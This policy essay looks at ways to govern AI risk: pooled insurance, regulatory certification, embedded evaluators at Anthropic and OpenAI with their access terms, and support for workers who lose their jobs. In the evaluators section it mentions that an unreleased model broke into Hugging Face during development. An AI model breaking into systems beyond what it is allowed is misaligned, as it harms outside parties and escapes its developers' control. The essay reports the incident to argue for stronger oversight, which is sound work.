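Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1 per cent chance of losing £50,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims, costing £500,000, and very rarely sees more than twenty, so £1 million is almost always enough to pay them. If every firm uses the same model and one faulty update hits them all, the average cost is still £500,000 a year, but the insurer has to pay £50 million at once about once a century. This may be one reason why several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley,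 had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, as the Financial Times reported in November 2025.

American law requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a common fund if any of them has a serious accident. AI companies could form a similar pool, but the careless ones would have little reason to join unless the law required it.

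### Certification by sector regulators

Regulators can also keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. It relies on evidence from the maker and can refuse a device or order a recall. Most of these devices qualified by being similar to one already on sale, a route that often requires no new trial with patients.

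Some products never reach the regulator. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool for years without FDA authorisation, and the FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in April 2024. Updates are also difficult, because a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. Since 2022, American law has let a maker agree in advance with the FDA on which changes it may make and how it will test them. This works best for narrow software, because the maker of a general model often can't predict how an update will change it.

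A certifier can also depend too heavily on the company it certifies. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Boeing made a flight-control program more powerful late in development, and key officials did not learn of the change. The program contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Regulators can also approve autonomy in stages. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could handle that class alone. The state used an existing programme that lets it relax rules for AI trials, so it did not need a new law. Renewing a prescription is easier than choosing one, so a good result would not show that software is ready to prescribe for new patients.

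### Evaluators inside AI companies

Sector regulators mostly judge finished products, but several of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company developing the model, where they can follow it through training and see how staff respond to warning signs.

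In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic compares the team to examiners who work inside banks. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

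EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe quite different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
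| Access | Like an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can reveal about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

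OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before it can publish what employees say (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

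The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and if Transluce found a similar danger in another unreleased model, it could not tell the public. But it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will see them.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what freer evaluators can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said publicly that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's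 redactions still make METR's findings on the speed of progress hard for outsiders to check.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, that its staff are too close socially to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last point is the most serious because, unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, an AI company can end a voluntary agreement after a damaging report, though it would have to explain this to the public. Legal power doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. American bank supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in 2023.

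Funding creates another conflict. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Donations are an alternative, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

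### Support for people who lose their jobs

A clerk can also lose her job because the software works well, and then she has nobody to sue. Her earnings may stay lower for years. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving employees who lost their jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25 per cent less than expected five years later.

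Governments usually offer retraining, but the evidence for general programmes is disappointing. A large randomised evaluation of the main American scheme of the 2010s found that personal help with career planning and job search raised earnings, but adding money for training did not raise them further within 30 months.

Training for particular local jobs has done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants, train them for one industry and help them with practical problems. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent. But the participants were mostly low-paid workers, not experienced ones who had lost a good job, and the screening turned many people away. A clerk who spends a year training for another office job also risks finding that AI can now do it.

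Wage insurance pays people part of the difference if their new job pays less than their old one, so no one has to guess which jobs will last. An American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A clerk who went from $40,000 a year to $32,000 would get $4,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the scheme probably paid for itself. Wage insurance would help less if AI made jobs scarce everywhere, because people have to find a new job before they receive anything.

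Cash payments would still reach them. An American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients could spend more, but they worked slightly less and did not find clearly better jobs. Cash therefore seems better at protecting people from poverty than at helping them return to work.

Any scheme also needs rules on who qualifies. The trade programme required evidence that foreign competition had caused the job losses. Proving that AI caused a job loss would often be harder, since a firm may cut a job by not replacing a clerk who leaves. Supporting everyone who loses a job would cost more but avoid years of argument over causes.

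### Whether governments can do this in time

Governments may lack the staff and money for all this. The EU's AI Office has a small safety team, and Congress let the American trade programme stop taking new applicants in 2022. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI could create problems faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage could be hard to reverse. Mass unemployment, for example, might cause unrest that is harder to deal with than the initial job losses.

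The objection is strongest against plans that require new agencies and new experts. NASA's reporting system began 16 months after the TWA crash because two existing agencies agreed to set it up. Many of the other measures can also start in some form under existing law, at least in the United States.

| Measure | Can start now | Needs new law, and probably years |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Voluntary sharing, extra questions on fraud forms | Compulsory reports, investigators who can demand evidence |
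| Liability | Suits under consumer-protection law | Strict liability, clear rules for harm across borders |
| Insurance | Conditions for covering AI agents | Compulsory cover and a common pool |
| Certification | Medical-device reviews, limited trials | Approval of general-purpose models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreements with willing companies | Access that a company cannot withdraw |
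| Support for workers | More help with job search | Wage insurance for everyone who loses a job |

Voluntary incident sharing and outside evaluation can start now, but they tend to miss the companies that most need watching, because a careless developer can decline to take part. They still make later laws easier to write, because a legislature considering compulsory access will be able to compare METR's terms with Transluce's and see which restrictions kept important findings from the public. It could then require every large developer to accept the better terms, and pay established evaluators through a levy on the industry while it builds its own expertise.
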